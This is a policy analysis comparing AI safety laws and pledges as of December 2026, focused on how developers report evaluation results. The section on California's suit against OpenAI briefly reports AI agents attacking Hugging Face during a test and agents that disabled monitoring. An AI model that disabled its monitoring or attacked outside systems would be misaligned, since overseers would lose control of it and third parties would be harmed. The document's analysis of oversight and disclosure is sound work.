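Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a shift from transparency to verification.

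Under the Illinois Act, the developer still publishes only summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the Act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the audit results. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the rest of the Act is largely modelled on the California and New York laws, so its rules on redactions are probably similar.

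Lawyers describe the Illinois audit as a compliance audit, which compares what a developer did with what it was supposed to do. If the developer promised in its framework to run a hacking test before each release, the auditor can check that it ran one. If the developer ran a second hacking test and didn't report it, that wouldn't breach the framework unless the developer had also promised to report every test. An auditor who found the unreported test could still ask whether the published summary was misleading. The developer also hires the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

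### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and to document the work. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the threshold in the American states' laws.

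The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way. This link to the Act gives the code more legal weight than an ordinary industry pledge.

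A signatory sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the signatory explains the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compares the scores with human baselines where there are any. The required report is much closer to one that follows STREAM than to a California summary.

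The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. In the earlier example of 250 attempts, five random transcripts would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the 25 spoiled by a faulty tool, and only a 6% chance of including at least one of three successes wrongly scored as failures. The AI Office will therefore need to ask for more, at least for models close to a threshold.

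Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A developer that relies on either exception must justify it in the model report. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators in the field.

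The code still lets the developer decide which results are relevant. A developer could leave out an abandoned test with a faulty server as irrelevant, and the AI Office would have no list of tests to compare with the report. However, the AI Office can demand further documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it.

The public sees far less, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive material from the summary. Readers could therefore get a distorted picture, as doctors did of antidepressants.

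The EU's penalties are much larger than those in the United States. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for answering a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Because it covers incomplete answers, this is the clearest penalty for omission in any of these laws, though it applies only when the Commission has requested the information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If hiding a result saved such a company €20 million, a 7% chance of the maximum fine, or an expected loss of €21 million, would outweigh the saving.

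### The FRONTIER Act and two California bills

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would create national rules for advanced AI. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include model cards, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

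Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own published framework. The biggest would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. According to the opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by Amuse on X, this second requirement would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether following the framework as written would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

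This goes further than Illinois's audit. A verifier could call a framework inadequate for requiring only one weak hacking test, while a compliance auditor has to accept it. But a verifier could also approve a framework without checking whether the developer had published every result. The bill would therefore stop selective reporting only if a framework needed a complete list of tests to count as adequate.

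The bill was still in committee in September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. According to the office of his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If it passed in that form before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

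SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would as first written have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. A certificate is even shorter than the summary SB 53 requires, because it reduces all the results to a pass. The legal defence would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help a regulator exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't require developers to commission audits.

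The Paypers names only SB 53 when it compares California's rules with those of New York and Illinois. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so any of its bills that hadn't become law would have to be reintroduced.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control:

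- internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor's reports go to the board. The accord includes no commitment to publish them or any test results, so it needs no rule on redactions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it.

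Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord as a lighter approach than Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Neither the accord nor the order obliges developers to do anything. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect, because a company that advertises outside audits but doesn't carry them out might face a claim for misleading the public.

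### California's suit against OpenAI

California has already made such a claim about other safety statements. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face during a test in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

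The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of the company's misrepresentations and lack of transparency.

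OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when it filed the suit.

The reported allegations concern unsafe testing and promises about safety, not a dangerous capability score that OpenAI left out of a model report. The case may therefore not settle whether omitting a test is misleading, but it could show how closely a court will examine a developer's general claims about safety. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, so it would need to prove 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its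 practices, which could cost far more.

The suit also shows that openness can be risky for developers. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a number that comes from what OpenAI told his office. He also cites the company's published findings about agents that disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to write less down. A rule requiring the same records from every developer would make that harder.

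### Arguments over making it compulsory

Without a mandate, a developer can stay silent about its flagship model's dangerous capabilities, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did. California's legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53, finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A mandate also protects a developer that wants to disclose bad results but fears losing customers to a less candid rival.

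Opponents' objection that a law would freeze immature methods is serious for a law that names particular tests. For example, a law that had fixed a small token budget would now require tests that understate hacking ability. But none of the state laws fixes a test, and the EU's code calls for state-of-the-art methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for similar flexibility. The act would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and let the government revoke the licence of one whose work fails.

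The drawback of this flexibility is that when the law doesn't choose the tests, the developer or its verifier does. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by specifying what developers must report while letting them decide how to test. For example, it could require them to list the tests they started, the model version, and the number of attempts and successes, which would mean the same thing whatever the token budget.

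The second objection, for which critics have better evidence, is that mandates invite minimal compliance. The leading developers' model reports already contain far more than SB 53 requires. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise cutting them down to short summaries, since the attorney general could call any extra detail misleading. Experience elsewhere suggests that mandates do more to get reports filed than to make them accurate. Drug trials covered by the US reporting law were much more likely than other trials to have posted results, but Gujarat's compulsory audits produced false readings for years.

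There may also be too few auditors. Amuse on X compares the FRONTIER Act to bridge inspections where only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, and argues that the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. Established companies could survive the wait, but new ones might not. Amuse on X is also suspicious of OpenAI's support for parts of the bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* confirms that a top executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews. The sponsors have partly addressed these concerns. Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier, and a federal watchdog would report each year on the verifiers' capacity and independence. A shortage would be a good reason to phase in audits, as Illinois has done, but not to delay requiring a list of tests, which needs no auditor.

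Others think the proposed mandates are too weak. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. A yearly audit might not examine a model's tests until the model has been in use for months, and by then the developer may have deleted the logs. According to Amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer has said that outside audits alone aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models. A government review before release would avoid the delay, but officials could then choose which findings the public sees.

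### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Results to report, and to whom | Required outside check | What can stay secret | Omission or falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice.** Act in force; code voluntary, but a route to compliance | All relevant results and random samples to the AI Office; at most a summary to the public | External evaluators, with two exceptions | Commercially sensitive material, in the public version | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
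| **California SB 53.** In force | Summary to the public; summaries on internal use to the state | None | Trade secrets and security matters, with a justification | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act.** Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California; DIGIT may add requirements | None | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315.** Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Summary to the public | Yearly independent compliance audit | Probably as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
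| **FRONTIER Act.** Bill, in committee in September | Model cards and frameworks to the public | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Unclear | Binds no one unless passed |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405.** Bills from the 2025–26 session | None directly | Voluntary certification; register of auditors | – | Bind no one unless passed |
| **White House Accord.** Voluntary | None to the public; auditors' reports to a board committee | External auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company | Everything | No penalty |
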